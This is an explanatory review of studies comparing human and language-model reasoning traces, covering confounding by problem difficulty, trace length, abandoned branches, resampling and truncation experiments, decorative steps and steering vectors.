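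Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models. Sequential organisation, or putting steps in order, scored 67% higher in the models. The three exceptions were context awareness, which scored 21.6% higher in people; self-awareness, 7.5% higher in people; and spatial organisation, almost absent from both.

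Li and colleagues put most weight on the first two exceptions, because both are meta-cognitive controls. The difference in self-awareness is too fragile to support much. About 80% of the model traces were correct, judging from the published averages, compared with 38% of the human ones, so the overall figures largely compare successful models with unsuccessful people. Separating the traces by outcome changes the result:

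| Average score (0 to 2, adjusted for length) | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Context awareness | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Selective attention | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
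| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Among correct traces, the models score slightly higher on self-awareness than people do. People show self-awareness a little more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, perhaps because it includes admitting that they are stuck.

The length adjustment multiplies each score by ln 368 / ln w, where w is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the overall median. This raises the scores of a typical human transcript (326 words) by 2% and lowers those of a typical model trace (475 words) by 4%. Without the adjustment, the 7.5% difference in self-awareness would nearly disappear. The difference in context awareness is larger and remains after both checks.

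### How failed traces differ

Twelve elements were significantly more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones for both people and models, including forward chaining, selective attention (picking out the relevant details) and breaking a problem into parts. The differences in how often each element appeared in correct and incorrect traces were also fairly similar for the two groups, with a correlation of 0.62 across the elements.

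People tended to be much less coherent when they got a problem wrong, whereas the models' reasoning was almost as coherent behind wrong answers as behind right ones. Coherence is therefore a weak guide to whether a model has gone wrong. The main things missing from the models' failed traces were verification and evaluation.

Part of this pattern may come from the mix of problems. Verification and evaluation are also the two elements that fell most from story problems to case analyses in the models' traces. Across all 28 elements, the published figures for that change correlate at −0.85 with the models' gap between correct and incorrect traces, and at −0.84 for people. If either group failed more often on case analyses, its failed traces would contain less verification for that reason alone. "Correct" is also defined loosely for case analyses: it means that GPT-4.1 rated the answer at least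 as good as a reference answer.

The NPMI scores avoid the first difficulty because the researchers calculated them within one type of problem. For case analyses, selective attention scored 0.63 in people and 0.36 in models. Logical coherence scored 0.48 in people and 0.04 in models, because 99% of the model traces showed it. Within this type of problem, both elements were therefore associated with success, more strongly in people. The size of the difference between the groups is uncertain because NPMI also depends on how often each group is right.

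The successful paths for people and models shared five of their seven elements. Typical model paths often started constructing a solution, while successful ones first picked out the features that mattered (selective attention). However, a program built each path by joining the strongest links from many traces, so there may be no single trace that follows a whole path. The contrast is also weaker for the case analyses that people attempted, where selective attention is the third element even in the models' typical path.

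### When the problem is ill-defined

Moving from story problems to case analyses changed people's and models' reasoning in some of the same ways. Both used less step-by-step forward chaining and more abstraction. But the models cut back sharply on several kinds of self-monitoring that people largely kept:

| Change from story problems to case analyses | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
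| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |

Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that people monitor themselves more when they are uncertain, while models do so when there is something definite to check. They suggest that researchers' priorities contribute. Of the 1,598 papers on language-model reasoning they examined, 54% included verification in their design and 13% included self-awareness. They searched for papers on each element separately, so these percentages describe their search results and not the field.

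The models' drop in checking looks less dramatic given how high it started. If the diagnosis problems fell about halfway between the other two types, the models' verification score went from roughly 1.05 to 0.29, and people's from 0.49 to 0.33. Evaluation would also have fallen to about the human level. On this estimate, the models check definite answers far more than people do and open-ended ones about as much. Of the elements in the table, only self-awareness would end up clearly lower in the models than in people.

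### What changed since the first version

The first version, from November 2025, drew a sharper contrast between people and models. It had only 18 human participants, and its comparison relied on 30 hand-labelled traces.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Strongly present in 49% of human and 19% of model traces | 7.5% higher in people |
| Abstraction | 54% of human and 36% of model traces | 61% higher in models |
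| Monitoring | "humans deploy meta-cognitive monitoring while models do not" | Evaluation 54% higher in models |
| Hierarchy | People nest ideas, while models use "shallow sequential chaining" | Hierarchical organisation more than twice as high in models |

The two versions used different problems, annotators and measures, so some of the reversals may not be due to the extra participants. The revised figures are still better evidence, because they come from far more people and from problems that both people and models attempted. Li and colleagues now conclude that models show nearly all the elements of human reasoning but use them differently. The later data do not support the study's earlier conclusion that models lack self-monitoring.

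### Guiding models along a successful path

If models have the right elements but use them badly, a prompt might help. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the successful path for each type of problem into written instructions. The instructions for a dilemma, for example, begin with identifying the central conflict and the affected parties. The researchers placed the instructions before each question and tested 15 models on 50 problems from each of 11 types. They aimed for an even split between problems the model had originally got right and problems it had got wrong, so that they could detect damage as well as improvement.

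| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most accurate models | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Five least accurate models | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

The strongest models gained 18.8 points on dilemmas, 8.4 on case analyses and only 2.0 on design problems. DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the smallest models, lost 13.1 points overall. The researchers suggest that weak models struggle to follow a long plan and solve the problem at the same time. However, a model's accuracy does not fully explain its gains or losses. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B, also in the weakest group, gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems and lost 22.7 on well-structured ones.

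The results for individual models changed a lot between versions. In the first, guidance raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on diagnosis problems by 66.7% of its original value, but in the revision, guidance lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. The first version also excluded design problems because every model scored zero on them after guidance, which looks more like a fault in the prompt or the grading than a failure of reasoning. Both versions report the broad finding that guidance helps stronger models more.

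Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have useful abilities that they don't use unprompted. That is plausible, since the instructions contain no answers. But the study compared guidance only with no guidance, and the prompt for dilemmas is 1,215 words long. Any careful checklist might have produced much of the gain. The largest improvement also came on questions without a definite right answer. In the paper's first version, the reference answers for such questions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the instructions. If the revision kept those reference answers, guided answers may have scored better partly because they resembled Claude's. A prompt of the same length, with the same elements in a random order, would show whether the order helps.

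### From similar text to similar reasoning

Model traces almost inevitably resemble human transcripts to some degree, because models learn from human writing and DeepSeek edited some of R1's training traces to sound conversational. A model could learn where a person would write "let me check" without learning to check anything. The shared elements therefore show that models can produce the kinds of statements people make while reasoning, in roughly suitable places, but not that the same operations produce those statements in both.

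The first version includes an example in which a participant and R1 consider whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The dominoes cannot, because the removed corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. The participant explained this in 166 tokens and didn't check it. R1 used 7,632 tokens, and in the printed excerpts it wrongly claims that the squares on the diagonal alternate in colour and, later, that there are equal numbers of black and white squares. It still concludes that the dominoes cannot cover the board. Both used colours to reach the right answer, and an annotator could credit both with abstraction, but only the participant's argument works.

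Differences between the texts are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people leave well-practised steps unsaid, so the models' traces may be denser in elements partly because of what people omit. On the open-ended problem of reforming American healthcare, the person's transcript was longer than R1's trace, at 2,071 tokens to 747, partly because the participant was searching the web and reading results aloud.

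Speech and traces also relate to reasoning differently. The Game of 24 players did about as well when they were not told to talk, which suggests that most of their reasoning did not depend on speaking. A model generates its answer from input that includes its trace, so writing the trace can be part of the reasoning. Researchers can therefore rewrite a step and let the model continue from there, which they cannot do with people. Li and colleagues propose doing this separately for each element, for example by changing the result of a verification step and seeing whether the answer changes.

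## Which patterns accompany correct answers

Most researchers studying which kinds of reasoning succeed have compared traces that reached right answers with traces that reached wrong ones, since editing a trace and rerunning the model takes a lot of work. These comparisons can easily mislead because a problem's difficulty affects both the reasoning and whether the answer is right.

### Confounding by difficulty

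Suppose R1 attempts an easy problem and a hard problem 100 times each. Its traces for the easy problem are each about 2,000 tokens long, and 90% of them reach the right answer. Its traces for the hard problem are each about 10,000 tokens long, and 30% of them reach the right answer. Within each problem, the slightly longer traces are right as often as the slightly shorter ones.

| | Right | Wrong |
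|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, 2,000 tokens | 90 | 10 |
| Hard problem, 10,000 tokens | 30 | 70 |

These data give no evidence that R1 would do better on either problem by writing less, even though shorter traces are more often right when all 200 are pooled. The right traces average (90 × 2,000 + 30 × 10,000) / 120 = 4,000 tokens, and the wrong ones average (10 × 2,000 + 70 × 10,000) / 80 = 9,000. The correlation between length and correctness is −0.61. Guessing that every short trace was right and every long one wrong would be correct 80% of the time.

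Statisticians call this confounding. Researchers can correct for it by collecting several traces for each problem and comparing them only with one another, such as by first subtracting the problem's average length from each trace's length. In this example, doing so removes the link.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, built their whole analysis on this remedy. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, mostly pooled their traces, and three studies from earlier sections fall at various points in between:

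| Study | Compared within a problem | Compared across problems |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | All main correlations (16 traces per question) | – |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Accuracy at different lengths on AIME (50 traces per problem) | Average length and repetition of right and wrong traces |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | A check on small Qwen3 models (8 traces per question) | Main scores for each behaviour |
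| Jiang and colleagues | Choosing the best of 10 answers | Prediction of correctness from tree shape |
| Li and colleagues (ThinkARM) | – | Regression on episodes |

### Trace length

For each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, Marjanović and colleagues sorted R1's 50 traces into five groups by length and calculated each group's accuracy. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. To combine the problems, they rescaled the lengths so that each problem's shortest trace counted as 0 and its longest as 1. Average accuracy across all the problems also rose and then fell with length, and the researchers call the peak a "sweet spot".

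Differences in problem difficulty can't produce this curve, because the method compares each trace only with others for the same problem. The far end of the curve is less certain. One unusually long trace stretches the scale and may leave only a few traces in the last group. Also, a trace that hits the researchers' 32,000-token cap stops before it reaches an answer, so it would count as wrong however good its reasoning was.

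R1's accuracy varied with trace length in a similar way when it multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. With numbers of up to 6 digits, R1 was always right, whatever the length of the trace, and with numbers of more than 12 digits it almost always failed. Trace length therefore seems to matter mainly on problems of intermediate difficulty for the model.

Correct traces were also much shorter than wrong ones on average, on AIME and on two easier sets, MATH-500 and the grade-school set GSM8K. This is weaker evidence because R1 attempted each problem in the two easier sets only once, so the correct and wrong traces come from different problems, as in the invented example. Wrong traces also repeated more 5-grams, but the same objection applies. Wang's comparison, which adjusted for both length and problem, is better evidence that repetition accompanies wrong answers.

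Marjanović and colleagues offer two explanations for why very long traces fail. R1 may start down a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it when checking, and settle on another. Stopping R1 earlier would help in the second case, but in the first it would only save tokens, because the length is a symptom of R1 lacking a workable approach. The round-table trace, in which R1 reaches 720 and then doubts it, shows how the second kind of failure can begin, but the length curves cannot show how common each kind is.

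The researchers claim that each problem has its own best range of reasoning length, beyond which accuracy drops. They caution that their results don't count against longer reasoning in general, since a problem that R1 can't solve in 2,000 tokens may well need 10,000. On GSM8K, where R1 averaged 1,388 tokens, they found that a token limit could cut its output by nearly half with little loss of accuracy.

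Feng and colleagues looked for the same link in ten reasoning models, including R1, two of its distilled models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. They subtracted each question's average length and average result from the values for each trace, then correlated the differences. This analysis excludes questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because the results don't vary.

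For most of the models, shorter traces were more often correct in both subjects. In mathematics, this pattern was most consistent on harder questions, while some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces on easier ones. These results fit the part of the AIME curve where accuracy falls as traces get longer. They don't test the part where accuracy rises, because a correlation measures only a straight-line trend.

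### Abandoned branches

Length is a crude measure, since a long trace may contain one long calculation or ten failed attempts. Feng and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning turned off, redraw every trace as a graph. Claude wrote the graph in Graphviz, a text format for diagrams, with one node for each step. It coloured the nodes to show which steps belonged to successful attempts and which to failed ones. The researchers then calculated the failed-step fraction:

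FSF = failed nodes / all nodes

A trace with 20 nodes, five of them on abandoned branches, has an FSF of 0.25. A step counts as failed if the model gave up on its branch, whether or not the step was correct. If R1 finally rejected 720 in the round-table problem, the steps that led to it would count as failed even though they were correct. A model that makes an early mistake and never notices it can have an FSF of 0.

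A lower FSF was associated with higher accuracy in all ten models and both subjects, making it a more consistent predictor than length. The position of the first failed branch in the trace made little difference.

Temperature, the setting for how random a model's word choices are, may explain part of the link between abandoned branches and wrong answers. The researchers drew each model's 16 traces at four temperatures, except for Claude 3.7, which ran at only one. If a higher temperature made a model both abandon more branches and make more mistakes, the two would be linked even among traces for the same question. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 showed the link too.

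A larger concern is that FSF may partly reflect that an attempt went badly, without showing why. A model that never finds a workable approach will leave mostly abandoned branches. Claude also read the whole trace before colouring the graph. It did not have the correct answers and was told to extract the graph, not to grade the solution, but it may still have recognised some mistakes.

FSF is useful for choosing among answers. Feng and colleagues had each model answer every question 64 times and kept the answer whose trace had the lowest FSF. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, this improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice, and it generally did better than keeping the shortest trace. They did not compare it with a vote among the 64 answers, which would require less computation.

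This test shows only that abandoned branches predict errors, though Feng and colleagues describe it as causal evidence. Choosing one finished trace over another changes neither trace. To find out whether the branches cause errors, researchers have to remove them and let the model continue, which Feng and colleagues also did.

### The shape of a reasoning tree

Jiang and colleagues convert traces into trees with a tool called LCoT2Tree, which relies on the language model DeepSeek-V3 for three of its five stages:

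1. DeepSeek-V3 summarises the trace as a numbered sketch of its main steps.
2. A program splits the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. DeepSeek-V3 labels each thought by its relation to the one before: continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.
5. A program builds the tree. If a thought belongs to a later step than the latest node, it continues the current branch. Otherwise the program goes back to the most recent node one step earlier and starts a new branch there.

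For the invented taxi trace, the sketch might have two steps, setting up the fare and finding the distance. The solution forms a single branch through steps 1 and 2. The check that starts at "Hmm, wait" returns to step 2, so it becomes a second branch from step 1, labeled "verification". A trace that goes straight to the answer produces a single line, and rechecks add branches to it.

The researchers trained a graph neural network, a network that takes nodes and links as input, to predict from the tree whether the answer was right. For each model and benchmark they used 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong responses, so guessing would be correct half the time. The results for R1 were:

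| Accuracy of prediction | MATH | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From length | 76.9% | 69.6% | 81.8% | 63.0% |
| From the tree | 80.3% | 73.6% | 81.8% | 75.9% |

Because the responses come from different problems, the results in both rows probably partly reflect problem difficulty. In the invented example, length alone predicted correctness 80% of the time, even though the two were unrelated within any one problem.

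The tree's large advantage on MMLU-Pro could have a similar source. Jiang and colleagues also trained the network to tell which benchmark a response came from. It distinguished a distilled R1 model's mathematics trees from its science trees 83.5% of the time, while predictions from length were no better than chance. Trees evidently contain a lot of information about the type of question. On a benchmark that mixes many subjects, the network could gain accuracy by recognising the subjects in which the model usually fails.

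Their attempt to choose the best of ten programs for each task avoids this problem, because all ten candidates answer the same question. On a difficult set of programming tasks, the program with the best-scoring tree was right 61.5% of the time for the distilled model and 52.6% for QwQ, compared with 56.9% and 47.4% for the shortest response. These percentages match 40 versus 37 correct out of 65 tasks for the distilled model, and 30 versus 27 out of 57 for QwQ. If those were the totals, choosing by tree solved only three more tasks than choosing by length for each model.

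The researchers also used a program that finds the parts of a tree with the most influence on the network's prediction. In wrong responses, it picked out four patterns:

- Over-branching: many explorations or checks from a single point.
- Step redundancy: many thoughts on the same step.
- Direct reasoning: a straight run to a late step with almost no branching.
- Skipped thinking: a jump over several steps.

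So both too much and too little branching can accompany errors. Jiang and colleagues counted these patterns in 100 wrong responses, so their counts don't show how much rarer the patterns are in right ones. They also acknowledge that a well-shaped tree can end in a wrong answer because of an arithmetic mistake, and that a model can guess the right answer even when its tree is badly shaped.

### ThinkARM's regression

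Li and colleagues asked which of Schoenfeld's episodes accompany correct answers. They took 500 traces from R1 and four other open reasoning models and described each with about 75 numbers: its length, the share of text before the final answer, the share of each of the eight episodes, and the frequency of each of the 64 (8 × 8) possible transitions between episodes. They rescaled the numbers so that each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change.

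They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a right answer from a weighted sum of the features. To discard weak features they used a Lasso penalty. The fitting procedure looks for the weights w that minimise

−Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)] + λ Σ |w|

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ŷ is the predicted probability. The first part is large when the predictions are poor. The second part charges for every weight in proportion to its size. If a feature improves the predictions by less than it costs, its weight drops to exactly zero.

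| Feature | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explore followed by Monitor | +0.41 | +51% |
| Explore followed by Analyze | +0.31 | +36% |
| Share of Verify | +0.21 | +23% |
| Total length | −0.36 | −30% |
| Explore followed by Answer | −0.41 | −34% |
| Explore followed by Verify | −0.45 | −36% |
| Share of Explore | −0.54 | −42% |

Li and colleagues interpret exploration as the point where successful and unsuccessful traces diverge. In their account, successful traces follow a tentative idea with a pause or more analysis, while unsuccessful ones keep exploring, check the idea before it is clear enough, or go straight to an answer.

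This hypothesis is reasonable, but the regression gives it little support. The penalty removed only about a third of the features, leaving 50, one for every ten traces. With so many features relative to traces, a regression can fit chance patterns in the sample. The usual safeguard is to test it on traces not used to fit it, but neither the paper nor its detailed appendix reports such a test.

The features are also correlated. Transitions are raw counts, so long traces have more of nearly all of them, and a trace with many moves from Explore to Monitor usually has a large share of Explore too. The coefficient is positive for those moves and negative for Explore's share, so their effects partly cancel in a real trace. The regression doesn't adjust for difficulty either. Hard problems probably lead models to explore more and to fail more, which could produce the −0.54 coefficient even if exploring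 did no harm.

The contrast between Monitor and Verify also depends on a fine distinction. If R1 writes "Maybe x is 3", following it with "Hmm, wait" (Monitor) counts in its favour, while following it with "Is that right?" (Verify) counts against it. GPT-5, which supplied the labels, chose Verify for about 12% of the sentences that people had labelled Monitor. Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by collecting many traces per problem and comparing what follows Explore in traces with right and wrong answers.

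### Behaviours that training amplifies

Nyandwi and colleagues wanted to know whether the behaviours that distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones are also the ones that go with success. For each of nine behaviours b, they calculated what they call Behavioral Lift:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

When models acknowledged uncertainty in text-only tasks, for example, they were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% when they did not, a Lift of −13.9 points. The table compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on MATH-500, then gives the Lift across all text-only tasks. Its last column comes from a separate check in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, attempted 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each.

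| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Lift (points) | Difference within a problem (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Self-awareness (noting missing information) | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 | +18.7 |
| Planning | 91.2% | 92.3% | +26.3 | +12.0 |
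| Goal tracking | 80.4% | 81.7% | +52.5 | +40.5 |
| Citing evidence from the question | 86.1% | 91.2% | +49.1 | +29.9 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Knowledge alignment (using the right concepts) | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 | +59.6 |

The first three behaviours are far more common in reasoning models, and they have the lowest Lift. The difference in frequency is only partly due to longer traces, which give a behaviour more chances to appear. Among text-only responses of similar length, the three were still more common in reasoning models in all but the shortest group. The researchers conclude that training amplifies behaviours that look like deliberation, but not the ones most closely tied to correct answers.

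The top of the ranking is less trustworthy than the bottom. GPT-4o had the correct answers when it labelled the traces, which is a serious problem for confidence calibration. A well-calibrated model should sometimes express doubt and turn out to be wrong, but GPT-4o labelled only 0.6% of the wrong text-only traces as calibrated, compared with 84.7% of the right ones. It seems to have treated almost any wrong answer as a sign of bad calibration, so much of the 79.6-point Lift may measure correctness. The same could be true of knowledge alignment, since a judge given the correct answer will look for a wrong concept in any trace that gets it wrong.

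Nyandwi and colleagues respond that GPT-4o rarely found calibration in lucky guesses (right answers with bad reasoning). But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, and it may have marked a trace down on everything once it found one flaw. Comparing traces for the same problem doesn't rule this out either. A more convincing test would hide the correct answers from the judge.

Self-correction appears more strongly associated with correct answers in the within-problem figures. Its difference of 26.7 points is close to that of confidence calibration and about twice its own Lift in the pooled data. The two columns cover different models and tasks, so they are not strictly comparable, but confounding would produce this pattern. Models have more to correct on hard problems, where they also fail more often, so pooling can hide a benefit as easily as it can falsely suggest one. The claim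 that training amplifies behaviours unrelated to success is better supported for hypothesis testing and acknowledging uncertainty than for self-correction.

### Checking and correcting

The studies seem to disagree on the value of checking. Feng and colleagues measured the share of each trace that was review, meaning text that rereads, restates or checks earlier work without moving forward. On the same question, most models were right more often when they reviewed less. Li and colleagues found that a larger share of Verify went with correct answers, though only in pooled data, and Nyandwi and colleagues found that self-correction went with success.

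Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies counted. If R1 rechecks the same sum ten times, its share of review rises without any correction. Self-correction requires the model to revise an earlier statement, and one useful revision is enough. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that R1 checks often but seldom works out what went wrong. The share of review is also a poor guide to quality, because one thorough check can take up as much of a trace as many empty ones.

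The link between review and correctness also varies by model. Claude 3.7 was an exception in Feng and colleagues' mathematics results, where its traces with more review were more often right.

The task also matters. Nyandwi and colleagues calculated how often models reached the right answer when GPT-4o detected at least one flaw in their reasoning. On MATH-500, reasoning models recovered in 40.8% of these cases and ordinary models in 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, reasoning models recovered in only 11.1% and ordinary models in 24.5%. The ordinary models also scored higher overall on LogiQA2 (58.4% against 54.1%). The researchers suggest that quickly recognising the form of an argument helps on these questions, so long checking has less to fix.

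## Experiments that change the steps of a trace

Comparing right and wrong traces can't show whether a check does anything, because a model that was going to get the answer right might have written the check anyway. To find out, researchers change something in the trace or in the model and see what happens next. In the taxi trace, the model works out that the ride was 6 miles, writes "Let me double-check the 6", recalculates the fare and confirms its answer. Researchers could test that check in four ways:

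| Intervention | What it would involve here | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Delete "Let me double-check the 6" and let the model continue from there many times | Whether writing the sentence affects the final answer |
| Truncation | Stop the model at "12 / 2 = 6" and demand an answer | Whether the model had its answer before the check |
| Insertion or alteration | Add a sentence, or change a number in the check | Whether the model uses what the text says |
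| Steering | Push the model's activations towards or away from checking | Whether something inside the model controls the behaviour |

### Resampling every sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to find which sentences matter most in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each of these, they took one trace that reached the correct answer and one that did not. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

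GPT-4o gave each sentence one of eight labels: problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management, result consolidation, self checking or final answer. "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" counts as uncertainty management and "Let me verify" as self checking, but either could start a reconstruction cycle in the four-stage scheme.

To score a sentence, the researchers had the model write 100 continuations from just after it and 100 from just before it. Each continuation in the second set begins with a new sentence in place of the original. Replacing a sentence with one that means much the same is a poor test of its importance, so the researchers kept only the continuations in that set whose first sentence was clearly different. They measured similarity in meaning with a separate language model and set the cut-off at the median. The sentence's importance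 is D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Matos and colleagues used to compare transition matrices. Here p contains the share of continuations that reach each answer when a different sentence replaces the original, and q contains the shares when the original stays.

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the model becomes less and less likely to finish with the right answer. In sentence 13 it sets out to convert the number to decimal first, and its chances of answering correctly rise sharply.

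In an invented example, 80% of the continuations that keep sentence 13 end in 19, the right answer, and the rest end in 20. Of the 100 continuations without it, 60 begin with much the same plan and 40 begin differently. The researchers use only those 40 to calculate the importance of sentence 13. Twelve of them (30%) end in 19, so the importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the researchers had kept all 100, and 80% of the 60 similar ones had ended in 19, the overall share ending in 19 would have been 60% and the score only 0.10.

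Plan generation and uncertainty management scored higher than fact retrieval and active computation, although the latter two made up more than half of all sentences. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern. This is probably because the calculations largely follow from the plan, so if someone deletes one, the model will usually write an equivalent.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried truncation, making the model answer after each sentence. By this measure, active computation sentences mattered most, and sentence 13 seemed unimportant because the model had chosen a better method but not yet carried it out. Truncation therefore attributes an answer to the sentence that produces it, even if an earlier sentence made that answer likely.

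Self-checking had low importance under resampling, and even that estimate is probably too high. The researchers left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, which is where a model does much of its redundant rechecking. But a useful check can still score low, because it changes the answer only when there is an error to find. The sample is also small, and the researchers say they did not formally examine error correction.

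Deleting a sentence once may also understate its importance, because models often repeat the idea later. *Thought Branches* (2025), by some of the same researchers, therefore proposes measuring a sentence's effect only in continuations where its idea never reappears.

### How often reflection changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what happens after a model's first complete answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, including R1-0528, on five sets of mathematics problems, and had a language model find every point where a trace reached an answer. They counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection, which is similar to a reconstruction cycle.

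More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, as in the robe trace. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer were mostly under 2% of the total. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because reflection can't improve an answer that is already right. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time and its final answer 73%, reflection has corrected a net tenth of the wrong first answers. That is still a small gain for something that can take up to half of the text.

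Kang and colleagues then built a system that stops a model once it has produced a few plausible answers. It reduced token use by 24.5%, but accuracy fell by up to 2.9%. That loss is about as large as the accuracy gain from reflection, so some of the reflections it removed were useful.

These results cover only checks on a complete answer. In a much larger follow-up to their graph study, with 1,260 traces from five models, Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models check intermediate steps more often than final answers (19.1 times per trace against 6.1). When such a check led a model to contradict an earlier step, a language-model judge rated 84% of the new statements correct, compared with 64% of the originals. The new statements were also more likely to lead to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). The study only observed traces and did not alter them. Also, since the judge rated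 64% of the original statements correct, either many "corrections" replaced something sound or the judge missed errors. Even so, catching a mistake partway through a solution seems more useful than rechecking a finished one, though most taxonomies call both "verification".

### How many steps have a measurable effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested steps of every kind by slightly changing the numbers in them. They then made the model answer at once and measured how far its confidence in its original answer had moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second test matters because a recheck looks useless as long as the model can still copy the result from the original calculation. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) averages the size of the two effects:

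TTS = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose that changing a check from correct to incorrect lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 93% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are changed. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16.

The researchers call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". In a revision covering models from 2026, these made up nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on the MATH problems, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Very influential steps were rare. On AIME problems, 6.4% of the steps from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored above 0.3. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, though some were self-verification.

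A further test supports the score. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces and had it answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy. But "decorative" is too strong for some low-scoring steps. The score depends on an immediate answer, so it has the same weakness as truncation, and a change of plan like sentence 13 would score low.

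### Easy and hard questions

Whether a model needs its trace depends heavily on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut traces from R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b at successive points. They made the model answer from each partial trace, and they trained a probe (a small classifier) to predict its eventual answer from its activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same partial traces and reported which answer, if any, the model had settled on.

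On MMLU-Redux, an exam that mostly tests recall, both methods often found the answer at the start, long before Gemini could identify it from the text. On a question about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had begun to reason. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers call such text "performative".

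On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved as the trace went on. For R1, they improved at almost the same rate as Gemini, which suggests that R1 was working out the answer as it wrote. The results on the two exams differed less for gpt-oss.

Boppana and colleagues also found that reconsiderations made up 1.5% of R1's steps in MMLU traces where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 3.3% in the others. Their summary describes such turning points as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but in these figures they are only about twice as common when the model is less certain. R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the prediction on MMLU but not on GPQA, while gpt-oss's tended to come before one. A "Wait" is therefore some evidence that R1 is uncertain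 about a question, but weak evidence that its answer has just changed.

### Steering the activations

If a label such as "backtracking" corresponds to something inside a model, researchers should be able to find it and turn it up or down. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, tried this on three distilled R1 models before their clustering study. GPT-4o labelled the models' responses to 500 varied tasks. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated

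u = (mean activations in passages with the behaviour) − (mean activations overall)

and added u to the activations of one layer while the model was writing, or subtracted it. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The vectors for expressing uncertainty and testing examples worked in the same way.

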